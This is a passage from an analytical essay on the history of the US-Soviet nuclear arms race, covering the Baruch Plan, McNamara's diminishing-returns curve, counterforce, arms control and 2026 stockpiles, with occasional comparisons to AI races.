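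The order of the steps was at least as hard to settle as the veto, which got most of the attention, because each government wanted the other to go first. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and held back its own programme while the Americans still had an arsenal. Even if it succeeded, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs first, without being sure it could detect whether anyone else was building them.

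Researchers who study the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI disagree somewhat about the main reason it failed. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues blame the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance, while Zaidi and Dafoe also point to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Perhaps no version would have succeeded. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. After the United States had used the bomb twice, a Soviet leader might reasonably have wanted one of his own before discussing a ban.

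### Why the United States did not attack

If the monopoly was bound to end, the United States could have tried to use it while it lasted. The military historian Gentile finds widespread support after 1945 for the idea of preventive war, meaning a strike on a country before it becomes able to attack. But Americans liked to think that their country never struck first, so leaders who favoured the idea tended to discuss it cryptically. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, argued openly in August 1950 for a war to secure peace, the government disowned his remarks.

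The practical objections were just as strong. In 1946 and 1947 the United States could not have destroyed much of the Soviet Union with the bombs it had. By 1949 it could have done terrible damage, but Harmon and colleagues expected the Soviet army to advance anyway, and America's allies would have been in its path. The arsenal was also becoming large enough to be worth using at about the time the monopoly ended. In *NSC 68* the National Security Council considered war as one of four options and rejected it in favour of a faster build-up of Western strength.

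### How the Soviet Union caught up

Stalin had learned of Britain's bomb research by September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The spies supplied enough detail for Soviet engineers to base their first bomb closely on the American plutonium design. The engineers therefore didn't have to search for a design that worked, though they still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stalin ordered an all-out effort soon after Hiroshima, so the American success gave the Soviet Union more reason to hurry. It tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

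It is hard to say how much longer the monopoly would have lasted without spies. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that in September 1944 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, and his deputy James Conant predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. Their forecast suggests that a capable country could have caught up fairly quickly even without spies. But it may have come true only because espionage made up for Soviet weaknesses they had underestimated. Stuart Symington, the air force secretary, thought the Soviets had shown far more technical ability than even the most pessimistic American experts had expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*.

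According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this history to AI and expects that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Ord expects these leaks to keep rivals close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work. Whether leaked ideas would keep AI rivals that close depends on what else they would need.

### A finish line, or a step in one long race

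When Shah said in 2019 that nobody could ever declare the AI race won, Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, replied that this was just as true of nuclear arms races. He thought it was a bad sign, because the competitors never feel free to slow down and test for safety. Shah was puzzled, thinking that surely a country wins once it has a bomb it can drop on somebody. Filan replied that the other country can then build enough bombs to destroy the first country's bombs, so the first country builds more, and so on.

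Shah accepted this account of what happens after the first bomb, but said he had been thinking of the race to build it. He added that the United States should arguably have used its advantage to stop anyone else from getting nuclear weapons. Filan still found it more natural to see one long race, because he knew of no lull before the major powers had large arsenals. He warned, though, that he mostly knew the American side.

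The United States did slow down in 1946 and 1947, when it built eleven bombs. A leader that is far ahead also slows down in Vickers's model of patent races, but the resemblance is partly accidental, because the American shortage was unplanned and Truman was dismayed to learn of it. Production then jumped in 1948, more than a year before the Soviet test, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. After the test, pressure grew to build a hydrogen bomb, and Truman decided to go ahead with one on January 31, 1950.

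Shah was right that there was a recognisable moment of victory, but as Filan said, it did not end the race. Filan's worry about safety fits the period less well. For about a year, while no other country had a bomb, governments seriously discussed handing the whole technology to an international body. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe regard this as a rare opportunity. The governments reached no agreement, but a clear lead did give the United States time to consider one. Shah's suggestion about preventing further bombs would have required using a handful of weapons to control what happened inside the Soviet Union, and the officers who studied an attack in 1949 did not think that even a much larger arsenal would force a surrender.

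### Why the monopoly was worth so little

One explanation is that racers generally expect too much from a monopoly. A bomb that can destroy a city is of little use in bargaining over the government of Romania, because the other side doubts that anyone would use it for that. Molotov's joke in London fits this account, and so does a conclusion the National Security Council reached in 1950, when the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. The Council concluded that atomic weapons could open the way to victory in a long war but could not, by themselves, improve the American position in the Cold War. The American monopoly had ended by then, but five Soviet bombs were hardly enough to cancel the American lead.

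The other explanation is that this particular monopoly was worth little because the United States had few bombs and was unwilling to strike first. Scarcity did matter in the early years. Had the United States kept up the seven bombs a month that Groves expected for December 1945, it would have had about 170 by the end of 1947, a number it actually reached two years later. It would then have had a substantial arsenal and no nuclear rival for about twenty months. But Harmon and colleagues assumed a substantial arsenal, delivered without losses, and still did not expect a surrender. At seven a month, the four hundred bombs that military planners wanted would not have been ready until late 1950. Groves hoped for much faster production, though, and nobody can say what a Soviet government facing a thousand bombs in 1948 would have conceded.

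It is hard to tell whether moral restraint or military weakness did more to keep the United States from striking first. Moral objections were real, but a war that exposed Western Europe to invasion would have looked unattractive even to a government without scruples. The United States may have held back partly because it judged, sensibly, that its bombs would not be enough to win.

The scarcity of bombs explains much of the disappointment of 1945 to 1947, but the evidence from 1949 and 1950 favours the more general explanation. Being first was worth little because the United States could not turn its lead into overwhelming force it could use before the Soviet Union caught up. But being first might be worth far more with a technology that gave its owner more time, or that its owner could expand much faster.

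The scientists of 1942 may still have been right to hurry. In the RAND model, the incentive to race depends on the gap between the value of first place (*A*) and second (*B*). The American monopoly suggests that *A* was modest apart from the war with Japan, where using the bomb did not depend on beating another country to it. But Szilard and Compton were thinking mainly about *B*, which for them meant Hitler having the bomb. Germany would also have been short of bombs, probably more so than the United States, but it would have had far fewer scruples about using them, and London was within easy reach.

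## Why extra warheads stop adding much

In 1947 the United States had too few bombs to win a war against the Soviet Union. Twenty years later it had about 31,000 nuclear weapons, and a planner targeting Soviet cities from largest to smallest would have reached towns of 20,000 people after assigning 850 of them.

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, used a test called *assured destruction* to decide when to stop building nuclear weapons. The test was whether the US could destroy a set share of Soviet people and industry after absorbing a first strike. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, two of his analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later gave the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. Their office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on target would kill about 37 million people (15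 percent of the Soviet population) and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another 100 would raise those shares to 21 percent and 72 percent, an increase of only 6 and 13 percentage points.

*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for NRDC, reproduces another Pentagon calculation that goes up to 1,600 warheads. The calculation used different assumptions, so its first two rows do not match Enthoven and Smith's figures. The last two columns follow from the others by subtraction and division.

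| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added hundred | Extra industry per added hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million (11%) | 50% | 25 million | 50 points |
| 200 | 46 million (19%) | 65% | 21 million | 15 points |
| 400 | 68 million (28%) | 74% | 11 million | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 94 million (39%) | 77% | 6.5 million | 0.75 points |
| 1,200 | 109 million (45%) | 79% | 3.8 million | 0.5 points |
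| 1,600 | 118 million (49%) | 80% | 2.3 million | 0.25 points |

The returns fall mainly because an attacker would hit the largest cities first. After that, as McNamara pointed out, each further warhead has to go to a smaller city than the last. The Soviet Union could not build new cities as fast as the United States could build warheads, and Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, describes cities as a more or less constant set of targets. (Military targets are different. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that the Pentagon wanted more warheads as it identified more Soviet nuclear sites.)

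Returns also fall within a single city. A 1979 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which McKinzie and colleagues quote, estimated the share of a city's population that *n* identical weapons would kill as

$$D(n) = 1 - Q^{\,n^A}$$

Here *Q* is the share of the population that survives one weapon, and *A* corrects for overlapping blasts and an uneven spread of people. If one weapon would kill 40 percent of a city's population, *Q* is 0.6. When *A* is 1, the second weapon kills 40 percent of the survivors, or 24 percent of the original population, and the third kills about 14 percent. When *A* is less than 1, the second and third weapons add even less.

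Making warheads bigger also has diminishing returns. A blast spreads in three dimensions but a city is roughly flat, so the area destroyed grows only as the two-thirds power of the yield. A one-megaton warhead releases ten times the energy of a 100-kiloton warhead but destroys only about 4.6 times the area. Planners therefore counted each warhead in *equivalent megatons*, its yield in megatons raised to the two-thirds power.

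### Where the knee is

McNamara's curve became famous for its "knee" at 400 equivalent megatons, the point where returns were supposed to fall off sharply. The knee is easy to see in the industrial figures. Each added hundred warheads destroys another 4.5 percent of Soviet industry between 200 and 400, but less than 1 percent after that. Deaths rise more and more slowly without a similar bend, so a planner who looked only at deaths would have had no special reason to stop at 400 rather than 600.

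The industrial figures also depended on how the Pentagon measured industry. It changed its measure in 1965, as the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) explains. The old index gave extra weight to war industries, which were close together, so a few warheads seemed to destroy a very large share of industry.

The standard changed over time. In late 1963 McNamara wanted to be able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of its industry. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he suggested 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry, while conceding that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack. Enthoven and Smith put the industrial share back at half. None of these numbers came from evidence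 about what Soviet leaders feared. The curve was a reasonable guide to when extra destruction became expensive, but the loss of Moscow and Leningrad might have been enough to deter a Soviet leader.

By the Pentagon's own estimates, another few hundred missiles would add little. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), Kermit Gordon, President Johnson's budget director, reviewed estimates for different numbers of Minutemen, the main American land-based missile, in 1969. With no Minutemen, the bombers and submarines could be expected to kill 50 percent of the Soviet population. With 950 Minutemen the figure was 69 percent, and with 1,400 it was 72 percent. On pessimistic assumptions, those last 450 missiles raised deaths from 29 to 33 percent. Gordon saw a growing recognition that "further additions serve no useful purpose", though he asked only for a slower build-up.

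### NRDC's recalculation

McKinzie and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1999 population data and a more modern warhead of 475 kilotons. They drew a circle with a radius of nine kilometres around each possible aiming point, chose the most populous circles that did not overlap, and counted how many were needed to cover a quarter of each country's population. It took 51 circles for Russia and 124 for the United States. It took 368 for China, because a quarter of its population was 320 million people.

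Fifty-one of these warheads come to about 31 equivalent megatons. Interpolating between rows of the Pentagon's table gives about 330 equivalent megatons to kill a quarter of the Soviet population. Part of the difference is due to Russia having far fewer people than the Soviet Union, and much of the rest is probably due to fire. McKinzie and colleagues chose a radius of nine kilometres because, in a model by the physicist Theodore Postol, a warhead of this size would start mass fires out to that distance, and they counted everyone within it.

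Their results are sensitive to such choices. They separately simulated attacks on Russian cities with either the 192 warheads of one Trident submarine or 150 warheads on Minuteman missiles. A standard blast model gave about 50 million people killed or injured in either case. Assuming that everyone was inside reinforced-concrete buildings cut that by more than half. But even if 51 warheads were too low by a factor of ten, the United States would have needed about 500 delivered warheads to meet McNamara's standard, and it had over 7,000 strategic warheads at the time.

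### From warheads delivered to warheads owned

A country has to own more warheads than it plans to deliver, because it will lose some on the way. Let *D* be the number it must deliver, *s* the share of its warheads that survive an enemy's first strike, *r* the share of those that work, and *p* the share of those that get through enemy defences. The number it needs is

$$N = \frac{D}{s \times r \times p}$$

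Suppose half of a country's warheads survive an attack, 80 percent of those work and 90 percent of those get through. To deliver 400 warheads, the country needs 400 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1,110. It needs about 2,220 if only a quarter survive, and about 11,100 if only 5 percent do. Extra warheads add little to a force that can already deliver 400, but the required force can grow without limit if a rival keeps finding ways to destroy a larger share of it.

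The Pentagon's cost estimates follow the same pattern. In 1965 it estimated the cost of buying extra missiles if its missiles proved less effective than expected. The cost was fifteen times as high at 20 percent of expected effectiveness as at 80 percent. The formula gives a ratio of sixteen, because a force that was just large enough would need to grow by four times its original size at 20 percent and by a quarter at 80 percent. The same memorandum put the ten-year cost of being able to deliver 400 megatons at $16.8 billion against the expected Soviet forces and $28.5 billion against larger forces with a missile defence.

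A missile's ability to survive an attack can matter more than its price. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966) compared Minuteman with Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. A thousand pounds of Minuteman payload cost $4.5 million over ten years, about a third as much as the same payload on Polaris. Counting only payload on reliable missiles on alert, the figures were $6.2 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris. But after a heavy Soviet attack, each thousand pounds of surviving Minuteman payload would have cost $62 million, while the Polaris figure stayed at $31.8 million. The published text leaves out the survival rates, but the tenfold increase for Minuteman means McNamara must have assumed that the attack would destroy about nine-tenths of it. He assumed no losses among submarines already at sea.

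A defender can also reduce the damage each delivered warhead does. In the Pentagon's longer calculation, 400 warheads would kill 51 million people instead of 68 million if the defender had a national programme of fallout shelters. Killing a quarter of the population would then take about 560 warheads instead of 330.

None of this seemed likely to exhaust the American arsenal. McNamara expected more than half of US forces to survive even if the Soviet Union fired every available missile at them. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, he said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he added that 400 of these would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The product of the three shares could therefore have fallen to about 18 percent before the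 alert force lost the ability to do that much damage. A year earlier, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), he had said that a nation can reach a point where more hardware adds no more security, and that "we are at that point".

A cautious planner could always assume something worse, though. The pessimistic figures in 1963 combined six unfavourable assumptions, such as more Soviet missiles than expected and less reliable American ones. An internal critic, whose comment the Office of the Historian also publishes, objected that even if each had a 50% chance of being true, all six would be true together only once in 64 times. This calculation treats the six as independent, which may make the combination look less likely than it was. A Soviet government determined enough to build a large missile defence would probably build more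 missiles too. Still, the critic reasonably asked how much insurance to buy against such an unlikely combination.

### Why falling behind might not matter

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, it would matter relatively little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis later developed this idea into the *theory of the nuclear revolution*.

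Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could do great damage to the enemy's cities. Relative strength mattered because the stronger side could protect itself by winning. A country with a second-strike capability can destroy a stronger enemy's cities even while losing the war. The enemy must therefore weigh what it hopes to gain against the damage it would suffer, and having more warheads does not reduce that damage. So Waltz thought comparing the sizes of two such forces was pointless.

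The force of 1,110 warheads in the example delivers 400 whether its rival owns 1,000 warheads or 10,000, as long as half of the force survives. If the rival's additions cut that share to a quarter, the force still delivers 200. On the Pentagon's longer calculation, 200 warheads would kill 19 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 65 percent of industry, compared with 28 percent and 74 percent for 400. Because extra warheads add so little on the flat part of the curve, a country there can also lose many warheads without losing much destructive power. A country that could deliver 1,600 could lose three-quarters of them and still deliver 400, which is McNamara's knee. This is a large part of why Jervis expected a secure state to react less to its rival's buildup.

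The theory is less able to account for what a leader would do after an attack. Paul Nitze, a longtime American defence official, feared that the Soviet Union could destroy much of the US land-based missile force using only a small part of its own. An American president might then be afraid to retaliate, because the Soviet Union would still have plenty of warheads to use against American cities. As Leitenberg describes the debate, Brodie, the physicist Richard Garwin and others replied that nobody, including Soviet leaders, could assume an American president would hold back. I think Brodie's side has the stronger argument. Nitze's scenario requires a Soviet leader to risk the whole country on a guess that one person would not retaliate, while American submarines are still at sea. But damage calculations cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides agree that the president would have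 enough warheads left to destroy the Soviet Union.

### Britain, France and China

If the theory is right, a state that only wants to avoid being attacked can stop at a modest number of warheads while others keep building. Britain, France and China did roughly that. In the mid-1980s, by outside estimates, the Soviet Union had about 40,000 warheads and the United States about 23,000, while Britain and France had around 350 each and China a little over 200. By 2015 the United States and Russia had cut their military stockpiles to roughly 4,500 each, while Britain had a little over 200, France about 300 and China about 260.

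All three might have stopped early for other reasons, such as poverty, protection by an ally, or a lack of technical skill.

Alliance protection is a good explanation for Britain, which assigned its nuclear force to NATO and bought its submarine missiles from the United States. But British planners also wanted to be able to act alone, and they required a force that could destroy Moscow. When the Soviet Union put a missile defence around the city, Britain spent about £1 billion modifying its Polaris missiles to get past it instead of ordering a larger fleet. It tried to improve *p* and kept *N* roughly the same. That fits a fixed requirement, although a government short of money might have made the same choice.

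France's small arsenal is harder to explain by alliance protection. Charles de Gaulle built a French nuclear force partly because he doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris, and he took France out of NATO's military command in 1966. French strategists argued that a weaker country like France could deter the Soviet Union without matching its arsenal, as long as France could do more damage than conquering it was worth. France could have afforded more warheads, though not tens of thousands, and after the Cold War it cut its arsenal even as its economy grew. The cuts are weak evidence that extra warheads added little, because the Soviet threat had also gone.

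China is the most useful case, since it had the least protection. It quarrelled with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and fought it on their border in 1969, while the United States was still hostile. Poverty and poor technology probably explain much of China's restraint in those years, and it did not deploy a missile that could reach the whole continental United States until the early 1980s. These limits explain its later restraint much less well, because its economy grew about tenfold between 1990 and 2015 while its arsenal hardly grew. China also had the technology to expand. McKinzie and colleagues wrote in 2001 that it had long been able to put several warheads on one missile and had chosen not to. Fewer than two dozen of its missiles could reach the United States at the time.

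So few missiles could not have met McNamara's standard. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that China had 20 missiles, that 20 percent of them would survive a first strike, and that 80 percent of the survivors would work and 90 percent of those get through. On average, about three warheads would arrive. If each missile's fate were independent of the others, the attacker would face a better than 95 percent chance of losing at least one city, which might well be enough to deter an attack. Arms Control Wonk (2011), an arms control blog, distinguishes this kind of minimal deterrence from assured destruction, which would take 400 warheads rather than three.

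The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. If an attacker discovered where China kept all its missiles, it might destroy them all, and the 95 percent would fall to nearly zero. From about 2006 China deployed long-range missiles on trucks, which are harder to find than fixed launchers. This raised *s* before China made any large increase in *N*, which is what a government would do if it cared about retaliation rather than matching the American total. China's arsenal has grown quickly since then.

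The three smaller powers also had an easier job than the superpowers. They mainly wanted to deter attacks on themselves, whereas the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend West Germany and Japan. France's threat to retaliate for the destruction of Paris is easier to believe than an American threat to defend Hamburg at the risk of losing Chicago, and officials who worried about this looked for options beyond destroying Soviet cities. The example of France therefore doesn't prove that the United States could have kept its promises with 350 warheads, but it also gives no reason to think that they required 23,000.

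## Why the nuclear build-up continued anyway, and what slowed it

The Pentagon estimated that 400 delivered warheads would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that more warheads would add little to the damage. The US stockpile still grew past 31,000 warheads in the mid-1960s, and the Soviet stockpile grew past 39,000 in the mid-1980s.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia (outside estimates) |
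|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1965 | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,000 |
| 1985 | 23,000 | 39,000 |
| 1995 | 11,000 | 27,000 |

Many of these weapons were artillery shells, short-range rockets, landmines, depth charges and anti-aircraft missiles, which had no role in destroying cities. By the late 1960s the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, mostly for the battlefield, to make up for what NATO saw as its weakness in troops and tanks. McNamara's curve never applied to such weapons. It did apply to long-range weapons, but each superpower still had around 10,000 of them by the mid-1980s.

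### Aiming at weapons instead of cities

*Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, usually to limit the damage those forces could do. Unlike the number of cities, the number of counterforce targets grows whenever a rival builds more missiles. According to Leitenberg, US war plans were essentially counterforce plans from the early 1950s, and Soviet doctrine also called for pre-emptive strikes until at least the late 1960s.

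This goal has no natural stopping point. Suppose two countries each want 400 warheads for cities plus two for every missile the other owns, and each missile carries one warhead. If both own 400, each needs 1,200. Once both own 1,200, each needs 2,800, and the requirement keeps growing. If each instead wants only one extra warhead for every two enemy missiles, both can stop at 800. McNamara briefly considered a strategy of limiting damage, but it led to open-ended demands. As Michael Krepon explains on Arms Control Wonk, the more targets the United States could destroy, the more the Soviet Union would probably build.

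Counterforce also rewards better weapons long after bigger ones have stopped helping. A standard approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/C)^2}$$

where *R* is the distance at which the explosion destroys the silo and *C* is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If both are 200 metres, *P* is 50 percent. Halving the miss distance raises *P* to 94 percent. Doubling the yield raises it only to 67 percent, because *R* grows with the cube root of the yield, and it would take eight times the yield to match the gain from accuracy. A defender can respond by strengthening the silo. Leitenberg's example is a moderately accurate missile that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one built for 2,000. Each side's improvement therefore gives the other a reason to make one.

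A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys about 800 of the other side's and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, it can fire 200 missiles, aim two warheads at each silo and destroy about 960, keeping 800 missiles in reserve. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that this makes striking first look more attractive and waiting look more dangerous.

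Leitenberg thinks most published estimates greatly exaggerated American losses, because they ignored how unreliable and inaccurate missiles might be in a mass launch. Submarines at sea would survive an attack in any case. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft judged a vulnerable land-based force tolerable as long as other forces were safe. It still recommended deploying 100 new MX missiles, with ten warheads each, in existing silos.

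### Missile defence, a false alarm and Congress

Missile defence was another reason to keep building, because it reduces the share of warheads that get through. American officials justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm the Soviet defence around Moscow if it were expanded. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two small defensive sites. But the United States kept installing MIRVs, and its number of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. Missile defence may explain why the MIRV programme started, but it can't explain why the programme continued after the treaty.

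The mistaken American belief in a Soviet lead in ICBMs had similar effects. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". His administration went on expanding the missile force even after a 1961 intelligence estimate put the United States well ahead.

Domestic politics had a large influence on the size of that force. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, while the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who wrote that McNamara had chosen a number large enough to satisfy Congress rather than one he could show was strategically necessary. McNamara accepted a few hundred extra missiles partly to avoid having to build several thousand. The Air Force still needed a Soviet threat to justify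 its requests, so domestic politics probably magnified the race incentive more than it replaced it.

American overbuilding also left the Soviet Union with a gap to close. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's later estimate that in 1962 the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons, against about 2,000 American ones. By 1973 the Soviet Union had some 1,600 ICBMs. Soviet leaders might have wanted a large force anyway, but they had a much better reason to hurry than the Americans did in 1958.

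### Whether each side reacted to the other

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the longtime RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the view, popular by the early 1970s, that American officials exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too much and so provoked the Soviet Union to build more. He compared US defence secretaries' forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the forecasts were too low, and the true number often exceeded even the top of the predicted range. Wohlstetter also showed that US spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than half since the late 1950s, so the United States hardly seemed to be racing.

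He was right that exaggeration did not drive American policy throughout the 1960s, but his forecasts began just after the missile gap, the most famous exaggeration. Spending is also a poor measure of effort here. Missiles were cheaper to run than large bomber fleets, and MIRVs added warheads at modest cost, so a country could spend less and still respond to its rival.

Later researchers looked for reactions statistically. One common approach, named after the economist Clive Granger, tests whether a rival's past spending improves a forecast of a country's own spending. In its simplest form,

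$$x_t = a + b\,x_{t-1} + c\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here *x* is the country's spending, *y* is its rival's, *t* is the year and *e* is the part of *x* the equation doesn't predict. If *c* is close to zero, the rival's spending last year adds little to a prediction based on the country's own past spending.

Kugler, Organski and Fox, in *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (1980), compared American and Soviet spending on strategic weapons and found little sign that either country was responding to the other. Each country's spending was better predicted by its own past spending than by its rival's. Williams and McGinnis, in *Sophisticated Reaction in the U.S.-Soviet Arms Race* (1988), replied in effect that such a test can miss a race between well-informed rivals. If each government can anticipate the other's plans, it responds in the same year, and the rival's earlier spending adds nothing to the prediction.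 They found that the data fitted this pattern, but a shared outside cause, such as a crisis that alarmed both governments, could also produce it.

The data are weak too. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of what Soviet defence cost in roubles, although Soviet forces had not suddenly changed. Stockpile counts avoid that problem but can mislead because they combine different kinds of weapons. Between 1965 and 1980 the US added long-range warheads, but its total stockpile fell by roughly a quarter because it cut other weapons, mostly older bombs, battlefield weapons and air-defence weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew nearly fivefold over the same period, so the totals alone look like the opposite of a reaction.

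These studies don't support the idea of a mechanical race in which each side matches the other year by year, but they can't rule out a looser one. Individual programmes, such as Britain's effort to get its missiles past Moscow's defences, give clearer evidence because planners recorded what they were responding to.

### The argument over the nuclear revolution

Waltz and Jervis expected a secure second-strike capability to make relative numbers unimportant, but the superpowers kept building, which is an obvious problem for their theory. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the theory itself is wrong, because a second-strike capability can be lost. In *The End of MAD?* (2006) they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces and concluded that it could plausibly destroy all of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) they estimated that the chance of a single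 American warhead destroying a hardened silo rose between 1985 and 2017 from 54 to 74 percent for land-based missiles and from 9 to 80 percent for submarine-launched ones. They add that better sensors make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green's related historical study, *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), argues that American leaders in the 1970s did not regard the nuclear balance as safely settled, and that they competed in accuracy and submarine-hunting because those were American strengths. He and Austin Long find that Soviet leaders worried about this competition. The Soviet Union spent heavily on mobile missiles, deep command bunkers and a system for passing on launch orders if its leaders were dead, which it would have had little reason to do if it had felt secure.

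Jervis answered that leaders often misunderstood their own situation and kept thinking of nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. This is a fair point about what states should do, but it concedes much of the argument about what they will do. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter offer a more practical defence, arguing that the United States could not significantly reduce the damage from a Chinese attack, because China can afford to protect its forces, and that trying would create dangers of its own.

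The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is hard for both camps to explain. If Kissinger's numbers are right, the United States had about thirty times as many strategic weapons as the Soviet Union. Kennedy still did not attack, and his advisers later stressed that losing even a few American cities would have been intolerable, which favours Waltz and Jervis. But Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and he might have bargained harder with an equal arsenal.

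The critics better explain why governments kept buying weapons, although the defenders give a better account of how little the purchases achieved. The critics' point matters more for the strength of a race incentive, because governments act on what they expect to gain. Lieber and Press's model depends on complete surprise, with Russian forces on peacetime alert and no launch before the warheads arrive. It is therefore better evidence of why Russia might feel insecure than of what an American president would dare to try.

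### What slowed the race

Mutual vulnerability was not enough to stop the build-up. By about the end of the 1960s, both superpowers could absorb a first strike and still retaliate devastatingly, yet the Soviet stockpile grew for almost twenty more years. The American stockpile began to shrink in the late 1960s, before any treaty limited it. This decline fits diminishing returns fairly well, but replacing old weapons with fewer, better ones would also have reduced the stockpile.

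The early treaties did not stop the build-up either. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides fitted their missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 12,000 warheads in 1970 to 30,000 in 1980. The ABM Treaty did remove one reason to build even more, because it limited missile defences.

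Cost had a similar weakness as an explanation. Soviet growth slowed badly in the 1970s, yet Leonid Brezhnev kept buying weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited the same burden in March 1985 and decided to reduce it. The world total peaked the following year at about 70,300 nuclear weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Ronald Reagan discussed eliminating nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that the talks broke down over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield. A few months later Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on the shield as a condition of a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and the two governments banned those missiles in 1987. American research on missile defence continued, so the threat of a shield did not have to cause a build-up when a Soviet leader wanted to end the contest.

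The largest cuts came around the collapse of the Soviet Union. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, which required deep cuts in long-range weapons. That September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its battlefield weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev responded in kind within days. By the time START I took effect in December 1994, the US stockpile was less than half its mid-1980s size.

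People disagree about how much credit the treaties deserve. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) notes that officials often attribute the decline to current or recent agreements, although the overwhelming majority of it happened in the 1990s. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits arms control with cutting the two stockpiles by about 80 percent, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*. These views are closer than they look, because START I was itself a 1990s treaty. Treaties probably made the cuts deeper and harder to reverse, and inspections helped each side trust the other's numbers. But the timing suggests that the change in political relations was the main cause, since vulnerability, cost and negotiations had all been present for years while the Soviet stockpile was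 still growing.

### The competition in 2026

The long decline has nearly ended. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. Military stockpiles, which exclude retired weapons, held about 9,745 warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. That was the ninth annual increase in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and Russia about 4,400.

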